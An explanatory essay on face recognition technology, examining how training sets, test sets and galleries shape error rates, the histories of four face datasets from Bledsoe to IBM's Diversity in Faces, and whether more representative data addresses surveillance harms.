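# Facial recognition datasets and surveillance: whether more representative training data addresses the harm

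## How face recognition works and where representation enters

Face recognition is software that estimates whether two images show the same person. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passport photos at border gates and helps police identify people in CCTV stills. Audits and official tests have found that many programs make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. If a program misidentifies Black women more often than white men, does training it on more Black women's faces remove the harm?

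The usual remedy is a representative dataset, meaning a set of faces whose make-up by race, sex, age or skin tone follows a stated target, such as equal shares for every group or the shares found in some population. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), which the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sponsored, reports a consensus that developers should fix unequal rates of false matches, for example by diversifying the faces they train on. Nikki Stevens and Os Keyes argued in 2021, from the history of four face datasets, that the politics of race in face recognition go well beyond representation. Judging between these positions requires knowing which collection of faces the remedy changes and which harm it is meant to address.

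Face recognition is used for two tasks, verification and identification. Verification compares one image with another, such as a traveller's face with their passport photo. Identification searches a stored collection of faces (the gallery) for a match to an image of an unknown person (the probe image). A gallery might contain custody or driving licence photos. A gallery of people whom the police or a shop are looking for is called a watchlist.

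A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes three ways British police use facial recognition. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches for a match to a stored image after the event. Live facial recognition compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist in real time. In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a chosen person with a phone and searches for a match on the spot.

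Guessing someone's gender, age or emotion from a photograph is a separate task from face recognition. Raji and Fried (2021) call it facial analysis in *About Face*, a survey of more than 100 face datasets. The two are easy to confuse because both use networks trained on large sets of faces. But a program can misjudge a woman's gender without comparing her face with anyone else's, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often face recognition would mistake her for another person.

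### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A face recognition program has three parts. A detector finds the face in the image, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic, whose settings developers tune on examples) then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called a template or an embedding. A comparator computes a similarity score, a single number that measures how close two templates are.

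A modern face recognition system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. Two numbers would place a face on a flat map. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that used 128. Such a system is trained to place all photographs of one person close together, whatever the lighting or pose, and photographs of different people far apart. Woodrow Bledsoe's system of the 1960s used measurements such as the width of the mouth, based on landmarks a human had marked by hand, but the numbers in a modern embedding do not stand for anything a person could name.

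Training produces that arrangement. Developers start with photographs that carry identity labels, so that they know which ones show the same person. Schroff and colleagues fed their network three images at a time: an anchor, a second photo of the same person, and a photo of somebody else. Writing d for the squared distance between two embeddings, which in their system runs from 0 to 4, they required that

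d(anchor, same person) + 0.2 < d(anchor, other person)

The 0.2 is a safety margin. Suppose two photos of one woman are 0.9 apart and a stranger's photo is 1.0 from the anchor. The stranger's photo is further away, but by less than 0.2, so the rule fails and training adjusts the network's settings to pull the matching pair together and push the stranger's photo away. If the stranger's photo were 1.5 away, nothing would change. Later methods keep the margin but change the geometry. *ArcFace* (Deng 2018) applies the margin to the angle between embeddings, an approach the National Academies describe as the "go to" one in the field.

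After enough of these corrections, the network can handle people it has never processed before, because it has learned features that distinguish faces in general. Which people those features can distinguish depends on who was in the training photographs. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives an extreme example. A network trained on images of only one Black person will probably associate dark skin with that individual, and will not learn the features that distinguish one Black person from another.

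Training can push two people apart only if both are in the collection, so a group with a single member there provides no pairs within the group. In a collection of 1,000 people, 100 members of a group form 4,950 pairs with one another, out of 499,500 pairs in all, so a tenth of the people supply about a hundredth of the pairs. Developers can partly compensate by seeking out the pairs that are hardest for the network to separate, as Schroff and colleagues did, but they can draw only on pairs already in the collection.

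### Thresholds and the two errors

Developers choose their own scales for similarity scores, some from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person. The software reports a match when the score is above a chosen value, called the match threshold. The system's owner sets this threshold to implement a policy, according to *Face Recognition*, a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Grother, 2026).

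A false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Suppose, for example, that ten pairs of photos that each show the same person twice score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.55. Ten pairs that each show two different people score 0.71, 0.62, 0.58, 0.49 and six lower values.

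| Match threshold | False positives, out of 10 | False negatives, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 4 |

Every row has errors because the two sets of scores overlap. A bank that fears impostors would choose a high threshold and accept that some customers would have to try again.

The example now includes a second group of people, whose faces the network separates less well. Pairs of different people from this group score 0.15 higher throughout, so the top four scores become 0.86, 0.77, 0.73 and 0.64. Same-person scores stay as they were. At a threshold of 0.70, the second group has three false positives and the first group has one. The difference or ratio between two groups' error rates at the same threshold is called an error gap. Operators do not simply give each group its own threshold because, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation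 of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a system usually has no means of adjusting its threshold according to who is in the probe photo. The operator could raise the threshold to 0.80 for everybody. The second group would then have one false positive and the first none, but each group's missed matches would rise from two to four. Better training changes the scores instead. If it lowered the second group's different-person scores to the level of the first group's, the gap would close at every threshold.

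False negatives come mostly from differences or flaws in the photographs, such as blur, bad lighting, a turned head, or years of ageing between two pictures. Adding more faces to the training data therefore reduces them less than it reduces false positives. Dark skin reflects less light, so an underexposed photo loses more of a dark-skinned person's features. For this reason, the National Academies treat unequal false negatives as chiefly a problem of cameras and lighting, and unequal false positives as chiefly one for the software's developers. False positives also have causes other than thin representation in training, including the resemblance between twins or siblings and very poor images, which can produce spuriously high scores.

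### Why larger galleries produce more false positives

Verification gives the software one chance to confuse a person with somebody else. Identification gives it as many chances as there are faces in the gallery. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the standard formula. If f is the chance that one comparison of two different people produces a false positive, and N is the number of people in the gallery, then the chance of at least one false positive in a search for somebody who is not there is

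1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 1 in 100,000, about 1% of such searches return a wrong person when the gallery holds 1,000 people, about 10% when it holds 10,000, and 63% when it holds 100,000. Operators of large systems therefore raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which causes more missed matches. The formula assumes that the software compares the probe with each stored face in turn. Most programs do, but NIST notes that a significant minority work differently, and that some of these keep the false positive rate steady regardless of gallery size.

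Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, perhaps the top 20 or 50, and a person decides whether any of them is a match. It returns a list even when the wanted person is not in the gallery, in which case every face on the list is wrong.

### Three collections called "the dataset"

A "biased" or "balanced" dataset can mean any of three collections of faces. One is the training set, which developers use to set the network's parameters. They usually assemble it long before any police force or shop buys the product, and it seldom includes images from the place where the software will be used.

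The test set is the collection of images used to measure the finished software's accuracy. It should contain different people from the training set, or the result will overstate that accuracy. Schroff and colleagues held back about a million images, which showed different people from the training images but had the same overall distribution. This is a sound way to measure average accuracy but a poor way to find differences in error rates between groups, because a test set with the same skew as the training set gives little weight to people underrepresented in training. For example, if a test set has 900 pairs from one group with a 1% error rate and 100 pairs from another with a 10% error rate, the program makes 19 errors in 1,000 and its owner can advertise 98.1% accuracy. A more representative test set would expose the problem, but it would not change how the software treats anyone.

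The gallery is the third collection, and the operator of the system, not the developer, decides who goes into it. The problem with a gallery tends to be that it has too many faces from a group. The National Academies describe how this happens with custody photographs in the United States. Heavier policing of some communities leads to more arrests there and therefore more photographs, which stay in the gallery even when prosecutors drop the case or a court acquits.

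Over-representation in a gallery does damage even if the training was perfectly even-handed. Most false positives occur between people of the same sex and similar ancestry, so a person whose group fills the gallery meets more potential lookalikes in every search. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call this the watchlist imbalance effect. Their formula extends the one above by giving comparisons within a group and comparisons across groups their own error rates:

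1 − (1 − f_within)^(N_own) × (1 − f_across)^(N_other)

N_own is the number of people in the gallery from the same group as the person in the probe image, and N_other the number from the other group. Let the software be equally good on groups A and B, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 within each group and 1 in a million across them. The chance that a search for somebody absent from the gallery returns a wrong person then depends on who is in it:

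| People in the gallery | Person from group A | Person from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 9,000 from A and 9,000 from B | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 from A and 1,000 from B | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first row has an error gap of more than four to one that nothing in the training set explains. To close that gap by training alone, the developer would have to make the software five times better at telling members of group A apart than members of group B. The other two rows show two ways to balance the gallery. Adding 8,000 people from group B makes the search riskier for everyone, whereas deleting 8,000 people from group A makes it safer for everyone. Making the data more representative is therefore reasonable advice for a training set but may be very bad advice for a gallery.

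### Four harms

The National Academies divide concerns about face recognition into poor performance and problematic use. Answering a question about datasets requires a somewhat finer division into four harms, each of which can affect a person without the others.

Error rates measure the harm of being wrongly matched, and who suffers it depends on the kind of search. In live facial recognition, it is a passer-by whom the software mistakes for someone on the watchlist. In a retrospective search, it is someone whose photograph in the gallery resembles a stranger on CCTV, so a person with no photograph there cannot be wrongly matched. Missed matches can also hurt people, for instance when a border gate repeatedly refuses them, although a miss in a police search usually benefits the person.

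Some people are searched more often than others, which is a harm in itself. If two groups face the same 1% chance of a false positive per search, and police run 3,000 searches on one group and 1,000 on the other, the expected numbers of false positives are 30 and 10. NIST lists search volume as a separate factor for this reason, alongside a group's presence in the gallery and the software's error rates. An officer who keeps stopping the same young men to scan their faces also burdens them, even when every result is correct.

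Facial recognition can harm people even when it makes no errors. A camera that accurately names everyone at a demonstration, or everyone who enters a particular clinic or mosque, reveals things they had reason to keep private. The National Academies observe that some harms become more salient as the technology gets more accurate, so any remedy that improves accuracy also makes those harms more salient. Work on bias often leaves them out. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, calls mass surveillance a serious concern but places it outside the scope of its report.

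The last harm is having one's face taken for a dataset without consent. Raji and Fried describe a wave of datasets that researchers built from search engines, video sites and photo-sharing platforms without asking the people pictured. The harm occurs when the photographs are copied, regardless of how well the resulting software works, and it affects people who may never pass a police camera. A developer who wants more Black women in a training set needs more photographs of them, which may also be taken without consent.

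## The history of four face datasets and what Stevens and Keyes conclude

Nikki Stevens, who has a background in software engineering, and Os Keyes, a researcher on gender and technology, studied the history of four face datasets in "Seeing infrastructure", published in *Cultural Studies* in 2021. They looked at who wanted the data, what they wanted it for, and whether people had agreed to have their faces in it, none of which can be learned from an error rate.

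Stevens and Keyes assembled an indexed collection of papers and chose four datasets as examples: the faces that Woodrow Bledsoe's team used in 1963, the US Army's FERET database of the 1990s, mugshots of dead people released in 2009 and 2011, and IBM's Diversity in Faces from 2019. They treat a dataset's manual as a product of the people and institutions behind it rather than a neutral description, so they count its wording as evidence too.

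Stevens and Keyes describe face recognition as an "infrastructural assemblage", which roughly means a collection of separate things that have to work together, such as cameras, stored photographs, labels, software and the agencies that run them. They also call it "not a single technology but an umbrella term for a set of technologies", in a passage that Taylor (2024) quotes in *FRT in 'Bloom'*, a history of the technology. On this view, making a dataset more representative changes one part and leaves the others as they were. They therefore look beyond representation, and suggest that attempts simply to "de-bias" data have limits and may have side effects.

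### Bledsoe's mugshots

Bledsoe worked at Panoramic Research with Charles Bisson and Helen Chan Wolf. Raji and Fried report that an undisclosed intelligence agency paid for the research, and Taylor also mentions money from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. The team wanted a computer to match a photograph of a suspect to a picture of the same person in a book of mugshots.

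The researchers marked each face by hand with a stylus on an early graphics tablet, and the computer turned the marks into a list of distances that served as that person's code. Taylor says the collection held 2,000 police mugshots. Bledsoe could process about 40 pictures an hour, so a file of that size would take 50 hours. He scored the program by dividing the number of guesses it took to reach the right person by the number of faces in the file. If the right person came up on the 20th guess in a file of 2,000, the score was 1%, and an officer could ignore the other 99% of the file.

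The people in the book were there because police had arrested them, and not all had been convicted. The developers of New York State's computerised criminal records system later recruited Bledsoe to solve what they called "the mug-file problem". His work did not give them automatic recognition, but it helped standardise mugshots for computer filing. Stevens and Keyes suggest that mugshots may have been the first datasets of faces, and point out that mugshot books became less useful as police added more faces. Automation was meant to let police keep adding faces without this problem.

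Bledsoe's program did not learn from examples, so it had no training set to balance. The mugshots were the gallery it searched, and people were in that gallery because they had been arrested. Even if the program had worked equally well on every face, it would still have searched only people the police had already photographed.

### FERET's volunteers

The Face Recognition Technology database, or FERET, began in 1993. The US Counter Drug Technology Program and DARPA, the military's research agency, sponsored it, according to *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure*. Raji and Fried put the cost at $6.5 million, which came from the Department of Defense and NIST. Photographers held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, using the same set-up each time. The first version had 2,413 images of 856 people, and the set grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people,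 about 12 per person. Researchers could get it on request.

Most of the people in the photographs worked at a military base in Maryland, according to Paglen Studio's *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017), which accompanies the artist Trevor Paglen's prints from the set. Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal field's ethical backslide*, a summary of Raji and Fried's survey, lists FERET among the early datasets that researchers made in photo shoots with the participants' full consent.

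In FERET, consent to help develop the technology was therefore separate from consent to be identified by it. The volunteers agreed to help develop it, but the sponsors valued it because it could be used on people who had not agreed to anything. By 1996, Raji and Fried write, government officials had embraced the face as a way to track and identify people without their explicit participation. The sponsors could quite easily have made FERET more representative by recruiting beyond the base and asking permission as before. That would have improved the research, but a drug suspect, or a passer-by who resembled one, would have had no more say in whether the technology was used on them.

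As its sponsors had hoped, FERET drew academics into the field and companies began to sell products. In 2000 NIST started the Face Recognition Vendor Test to compare those products. The first round used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people, close to the size of FERET. By 2013 the test had 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. That was too many people to recruit as volunteers, but government agencies already had their pictures from visa applications and arrests.

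### The dead arrestees of MEDS

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compiled the Multiple Encounter Dataset from mugshots that the FBI supplied. The first version, MEDS-I, came out in 2009 and the second, MEDS-II, in 2011. NIST put the dataset on its website for anyone to download. Keyes downloaded it and described the contents in *The Gardener's Vision of Data*, an essay for the online magazine Real Life. The files contained mugshots of 380 people, taken at several arrests over their lives. All of them had since died. NIST said the dataset was meant to help the FBI and its partners refine their face recognition tools.

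Keyes found photographs of people crying, people with blood on their faces and people with rough bandages over wounds from the arrest. One photograph in the manual shows a Black man in his fifties looking away from the camera with his mouth open in distress. The caption is "Example of Stasm Output Requiring Manual Editing". Stasm, a program for marking the position of facial features, had placed its dots badly.

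Keyes thinks the caption reflects a habit of mind in which researchers far removed from the people in their data stop seeing them as people. One caption is thin evidence of what the compilers felt, but it is better evidence of their procedure, which let a picture of a man in anguish be collected, edited and published as a problem of misplaced dots.

Black people appear in 47.5% of the photographs in MEDS but made up 12.6% of the US population, according to findings by Keyes, Stevens and their co-author Jacqueline Wernimont that Biometric Update reported in *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. The usual complaint about face datasets is that they include too few Black people. To match the population, the compilers of MEDS would have had to delete about five in six of the photographs of Black people, or add photographs of others amounting to nearly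 three times the whole set. Equal shares for Black and white people would have required fairly little change. A developer who thinks only about representation might well regard MEDS as a useful supplement to collections that are mostly white. But the people in the photographs were dead, and none of these changes would have obtained their permission.

The skew also has a technical cause. Ageing causes missed matches, so testers need pictures of the same person at different ages. Police files contain such series mainly for people arrested repeatedly, which meant that a reasonable engineering requirement selected the most heavily policed people in the country.

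MEDS was one of several sources that troubled the three researchers. In March 2019 they published an article in Slate, *The Government Is Using the Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*. They had gone through public documents and records they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Biometric Update, they found that NIST's vendor test used images of:

- children in abuse material;
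- applicants for US visas, from Mexico and elsewhere;
- people under arrest, including some who had since died;
- travellers boarding aircraft, and people suspected of crimes, from Department of Homeland Security databases.

NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions, and that it had followed its rules on protecting human subjects when using the data. It said the child abuse images were used because Homeland Security wanted to know which software might help its investigators, and that the images never left that department. NIST's answer is fair for those images, because nobody could sensibly have asked the children for consent and the aim was to find children like them. It is much weaker for the visa applicants, who had handed over their photographs in order to travel.

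The three researchers wanted more attention to regulation and less to the diversity of datasets. They also thought NIST unfit to draft the rules, and proposed that ethicists and advocates for immigrants, children and other marginalised groups write them instead. If NIST gave up these government files, it would find unequal error rates harder to detect, a drawback the researchers do not dwell on. A test that compares error rates between groups needs many faces from each, and NIST gets its millions of faces from these files.

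### What IBM measured in a million faces

IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019, saying it aimed to make face recognition fairer. In the company's own account, *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) surveyed existing datasets and found most of them badly skewed. In one well-known set 77.4% of the faces were male, and in another 94.6% had lighter skin. They also cited a finding that software was worse at estimating gender for dark-skinned women than for white men. That is a fault in facial analysis, but IBM presented its dataset as a remedy for face recognition as well.

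The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose owner, Yahoo, had released 100 million of its users' pictures for research in 2014. IBM's researchers checked that each link still worked, kept only pictures with a Creative Commons licence (a standard licence that lets others reuse a photographer's work), and ran a program to find the faces. They discarded black-and-white pictures, blurred ones, small faces and faces turned away from the camera, which left about one million faces.

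They then described each face in ten ways. A program located 19 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and from these it calculated distances, widths and ratios, including the width of the nose divided by its height. Other measures covered the symmetry of the face and the contrast between the lips, eyes and eyebrows and the skin around them. Software and human workers estimated age and gender. For skin colour the researchers used an angle that a computer can calculate from the image:

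angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

L is the lightness of a patch of skin, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b is its yellowness. A higher angle means lighter skin. If L is 65 and b is 15, the angle is 45 degrees. If the same person stands in dimmer light and L falls to 50 while b stays the same, the angle drops to 0, which would normally indicate much darker skin. The researchers averaged readings from the forehead, cheeks and chin, which reduces the effect of a shadow on one cheek but doesn't correct for a dark room. A dataset balanced by this measure would therefore be balanced partly by skin and partly by lighting.

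Merler and colleagues acknowledged that their age estimates came from a model that was unlikely to be fair, because its makers had trained it on a narrow set of faces. They also acknowledged that their dataset was not fully balanced, because Flickr's users do not represent humanity as a whole. They had concluded early on that they could not build a balanced set until they knew how to measure balance, and whether age, gender and skin colour were enough. At one extreme, they wrote, a developer could collect "the face of every person in the world", but they ruled this out as impossible and a serious threat to privacy. Stevens and Keyes note that IBM never defined diversity. With no stated target for its make-up, Diversity in Faces was not a representative dataset.

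It also lacked the identity labels used to train face recognition networks, so developers could not use it on its own to train a network to tell one Black woman from another. They could use it to study how faces vary or to train software that guesses age and gender. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, lists two studies that used it, one on learning fair representations of data and the other on classifiers that protect privacy.

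Critics objected to the measuring itself. Heynen's *Biometric Aesthetics* (2020) connects IBM's project with Alphonse Bertillon, who measured suspects for the Paris police, and Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. Galton overlaid portraits to reveal human "types", but he had already chosen the portraits by type. Heynen sees the same circularity in modern systems that sort faces into categories, and argues that IBM's initiative could not overcome it. Stevens and Keyes also point to photography's shared history with anthropometry (the measurement of the body) and phrenology. IBM's link to anthropometry is direct, since two of its ten schemes came from anthropometric studies, one of which compared "ethnic groups/races". But Heynen accepts that today's engineers, unlike Galton, want to identify individuals, and modern face recognition does not use nose ratios. The criticism therefore applies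 well to IBM's labels but less well to software that learns its own features.

### The photographers, the licence and the courts

In March 2019, the NBC News reporter Olivia Solon obtained a copy of the dataset from a source after IBM refused to provide one. In *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, she counted almost 200 values for each face. She showed photographers which of their pictures were in the dataset. Greg Peverill-Conti, who had more than 700 pictures in it, said that none of the people he had photographed knew about it. IBM promised to remove pictures on request, but Solon found removal almost impossible because photographers had to send IBM links to the pictures, and IBM had not published a list of those it held.

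HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) defended IBM against the headline that described the photos as scraped without consent. It had a point that they were "licensed", since IBM had used only pictures under Creative Commons licences. But these licences come from the photographer and cover copyright. Axios's *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) noted that the people in the photos had not consented. The guests in a wedding picture, for example, have not signed the licence, and Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags in a sample of the dataset. Harvey adds that many of the licences required IBM to credit the photographer, and that IBM credited nobody.

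IBM told Axios that the project was for research and would make the technology more accurate. That was less reassuring because IBM had also sold surveillance tools. Solon reported that after the attacks of September 2001, IBM sold the New York police a system that could search CCTV for people with a particular skin tone, and that it later offered video software that tagged people as Asian, Black or white. IBM said that these systems were not inherently discriminatory and that it would take no part in racial profiling. Solon's report does not show that the Flickr faces were used in these products. But people whose faces were used in the fairness project without their knowledge had no way to keep the results out of them.

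Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts what companies may do with measurements of a person's face without that person's consent, whoever owns the photograph. Tim Janecyk, a photographer, sued IBM in January 2020 in a proposed class action, summarised in *IBM Illegally Scanned Photos for Use in Facial Recognition Software*. Harvey gives the damages at stake as $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. If 10,000 of the million faces had belonged to people in Illinois, with one violation each, the damages at stake would have been $10 million to $50 million. In 2021 Judge Charles Kocoras dismissed several claims because they duplicated others, according to Biometric Update's *One biometric data privacy case dismissed, two more pared back by judges*, but the case went on.

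Janecyk and a second Illinois resident, Steven Vance, also pursued companies that had obtained the dataset from IBM. The suits ended in different ways:

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM | Dismissed by agreement of both sides |
| FaceFirst | Dismissed by agreement of both sides |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Won at summary judgment in October 2022 |
| Google | Dismissed in March 2024; settled in 2025 after the plaintiffs amended their complaint |

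Microsoft and Amazon won because the plaintiffs had failed to show that the companies' conduct took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, PetaPixel reported in *Microsoft and Amazon Get Early Win in Lawsuits Over Flickr Photo Uploads* (2022). Against Microsoft, the plaintiffs could show at most that an encrypted copy might have been stored on a server in the state. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* does not give the terms of Google's settlement. None of these outcomes decided whether a company may measure strangers' faces to make its software fairer.

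Canter, Tonsager and Leeds, lawyers at Covington & Burling, reviewed the suits in *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. In the cases that went to summary judgment, they write, the evidence showed that the defendants, who had received the dataset, had not used it to improve their own technology. For these companies, taking the faces did harm without improving accuracy. Copies of the dataset have since spread beyond IBM's control. Harvey's website, Exposing.ai, has part of its metadata and lets Flickr users search it for their own pictures.

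### Cameras that outlast a ban

Cameras, like datasets, are hard to recall. In another essay for Real Life, *The Bones We Leave Behind*, Keyes considers what happens when a city bans face recognition, as San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville in Massachusetts had done. A city that buys the software often also buys a network of high-definition cameras and a store of footage. San Francisco's ordinance prohibited the software but was much more lenient about the cameras and databases. Officers can still watch the video, and in Atlanta they did so around the clock.

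Stored footage can also be searched later. Suppose a city bans face recognition for four years but keeps recording, and then a new council lifts the ban. The police can then run the software on the old recordings and identify someone who went to a protest during the ban. Keyes supports bans but also wants cities to take down the cameras and unplug the servers. Keyes gives no weight to the crimes that footage helps to solve, which a council would have to consider, but the essay's account of how the cameras, footage and software fit together does not depend on how those crimes are weighed. Retraining the software on better data is just an update for the operator, and it leaves the cameras, the stored footage and the people with access to it the same.

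Keyes, however, disagrees with Raji and Fried about which part made the technology work. Keyes mostly credits better cameras, whose sharp video let researchers reconstruct a face in three dimensions. Raji and Fried date the breakthrough to 2014 and DeepFace, a neural network that Facebook trained on four million photographs of its users. On a standard test, DeepFace made 27% fewer errors than the best earlier system. Today's networks descend from that approach, so Raji and Fried's explanation seems stronger. It also implies that the training set is a more powerful part of the infrastructure than Keyes's essay allows, which is a reason to care who is in it.

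### How far four histories can go

Raji and Fried's survey of 133 face datasets, which contain 145 million images of more than 17 million people, indicates that the four Stevens and Keyes chose are not unusual in two respects. Like Stevens and Keyes, Raji and Fried find that governments promoted facial recognition from the start for criminal investigation and surveillance, and that datasets generally moved from photos of consenting volunteers to pictures from the web.

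None of the four datasets Stevens and Keyes chose is the kind of training set that modern face recognition learns from, with millions of photographs and a name or number for each person. Bledsoe's program did not learn from data, FERET and MEDS are tiny by current standards, and IBM's dataset had no identity labels. The histories are therefore more informative about who sponsored the technology, how researchers tested it and how a company tried to define diversity than about the collections whose make-up is supposed to cause unequal errors.

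We also can't learn from documents how many mistakes a better training set would prevent. Someone would have to train the same network on two sets of faces, compare the errors at the same threshold, and then find out whom the police search. Suppose a force switched to software trained on more Black faces, and wrongful matches of Black people fell from 20 a year to 10. Every fact in the four histories would still be true, including those about the mugshots of the dead and the wedding guests on Flickr. But ten people a year would avoid a wrongful match, and anyone arguing about the limits of representation has to take that into account.

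## The arguments for and against more representative datasets

Writers on this question take four positions: more representative data reduces real harm, helps but is not enough, is irrelevant, or makes things worse. Their policy views overlap, since each position has supporters who would accept a ban on at least some police uses. They differ mainly over what developers should do about training data while police and companies continue to use the software.

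### Being seen and being mis-seen

Alice Xiang, the global head of AI ethics at Sony, argues on behalf of people like the ten who would avoid a wrongful match. She uses three terms in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022). People are "seen" when developers use images of them to build or test a computer vision system, and "unseen" when developers use no images of them or of people like them. They are "mis-seen" when a finished system works badly on them, for example by failing to find their face or mistaking them for somebody else. Someone on a police watchlist is not "seen" in this sense unless a developer has also used their picture to build or test a system.

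Xiang's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Being mis-seen is an injury, even when it leads to nothing that a court would recognise as harm.
2. Staying unseen does not protect people from it, because police and companies use the software on groups that developers neglected.
3. Surveillance depends on where operators use the software and whose faces they put in the gallery, not on whose faces trained it.
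4. So leaving people out of the training data does not keep them safe, and the law should protect them from being mis-seen as well as from being seen without consent.

Xiang illustrates the injury of being mis-seen by imagining a day in the life of someone from a neglected group. Their phone does not recognise them. The fare gate does not either, so they queue for a human and get to work late. A café's payment system rejects their face, and a colleague has to buy the coffee. In the evening, the office lights go out because the building's sensors detect nobody. Xiang concedes that real systems rarely fail so consistently, but milder versions happen. In Florida, people claiming unemployment benefits had to wait two to six hours for a video call if the software could not verify their faces. Most of these failures are missed matches, which come more from cameras and lighting than from training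 data, so better data might help less than Xiang's argument requires.

The claim that staying unseen offers no protection is stronger. Police used face recognition on people of colour even though it was less reliable on them, and Xiang cites Nijeer Parks, a Black man who spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a false match. Xiang also explains why more data can help with faces when it would not help elsewhere. In the United States, police have arrested Black people for drug crimes at higher rates than white people despite similar rates of offending. More records of Black people's arrests would not make a program that predicts reoffending from arrest records fairer, because the records are skewed. But a photograph labelled with the right name is a correct example regardless of how the photographer came to take it.

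Xiang wants a legal right not to be mis-seen, which individuals could enforce through lawsuits or the government through audits. Some privacy laws treat using someone's face without consent as a harm in itself, but a person whom software misidentifies has to show some other legal wrong. Robert Williams, for instance, sued the Detroit police under the constitutional ban on unlawful seizures and a state civil rights law. The new right could guarantee everyone a minimum level of performance, or it could forbid software that works much worse for one group. If it only required equal performance, a company could comply by making its software worse for everybody else, so the right would probably need both requirements.

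The weakest premise is that surveillance is separate from training. This is true for individuals, because a gallery needs names, and police have no use for a million anonymous faces from Flickr. But developers often train one general-purpose network and sell it for many uses. A company that improves its recognition of Black faces so that phones unlock properly can sell the same network to the police. Xiang acknowledges that many training sets are not tied to a particular use, and replies that the law can prohibit police use. Where it does, better data for phones does little for police surveillance. But Xiang also notes that American bans cover only certain places. Elsewhere, data that improves recognition for phone owners also improves it for the police.

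### Better data with rules on its use

The Federation of American Scientists agrees that better data prevents errors but expects less from it. It argues that developers can narrow the gaps in error rates but cannot close them soon, and that much of the harm comes from what people do with the results. It concludes that governments should regulate how people use face recognition and decide where to ban it.

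It is hard to make a dataset even-handed. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the picture. Changing the training data also can't fix some kinds of human misuse. In one case, a detective got no results from a poor surveillance image, thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a picture of Harrelson instead.

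Some people would leave the data unchanged and check the matches instead. The Federation quotes a commentator who thinks that a simple rule requiring additional confirmation of each match would remove most of the risk of discrimination. The Federation responds that people tend to misidentify the same difficult faces as the software, and that they too are worse at recognising faces of other races. Human confirmation therefore catches fewer errors than one might hope.

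The Federation's own remedy is open to a similar objection, because police can ignore rules. New York's police have a detailed protocol under which a match is only a lead, yet they arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described. The Federation admits that this shows how hard it is to make guidelines work. It suggests penalties, such as barring evidence that police obtain by breaking the rules, and says governments could also require a warrant or ban some uses. These proposals seem right, but nearly all the Federation's rules are meant to stop people from acting on a wrong match. They would not help someone whom the police had correctly identified at a demonstration.

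### Watching people who cannot watch back

Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, objects to surveillance itself. In the 1990s, Lyons and two colleagues made a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen later used the set as their main example of how researchers force faces into dubious categories. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons mostly defends the photographs, but also asks what would follow if engineers and scholars fixed every problem with the categories.

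Lyons thinks more representative datasets would still not have made face recognition ethical, because surveillance is unequal by definition. The word comes from the French for "watch over", and the person under the camera cannot question whoever is behind it. Better data does not change that relationship, so "surveillance presupposes a bias that privileges the watcher over the watched" however well the software works. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in Common Dreams (2019), made a more practical version of the point. Stanley called inaccuracy "only one concern" and said that face recognition, "accurate or not", could enable surveillance of people nobody suspects of anything.

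In *How do we want to be recognized?*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, the Stanford anthropologist Nina Dewi Toft Djanegara reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting two meanings of "recognition". Recognition between people is mutual, and each person's sense of who they are depends partly on it. In computer vision, it is a one-sided judgement of someone's appearance. Toft Djanegara therefore wants researchers to ask what computers should not recognise, rather than how to include more people. Part of the essay is about facial analysis rather than face recognition, but the point about one-sidedness applies to both.

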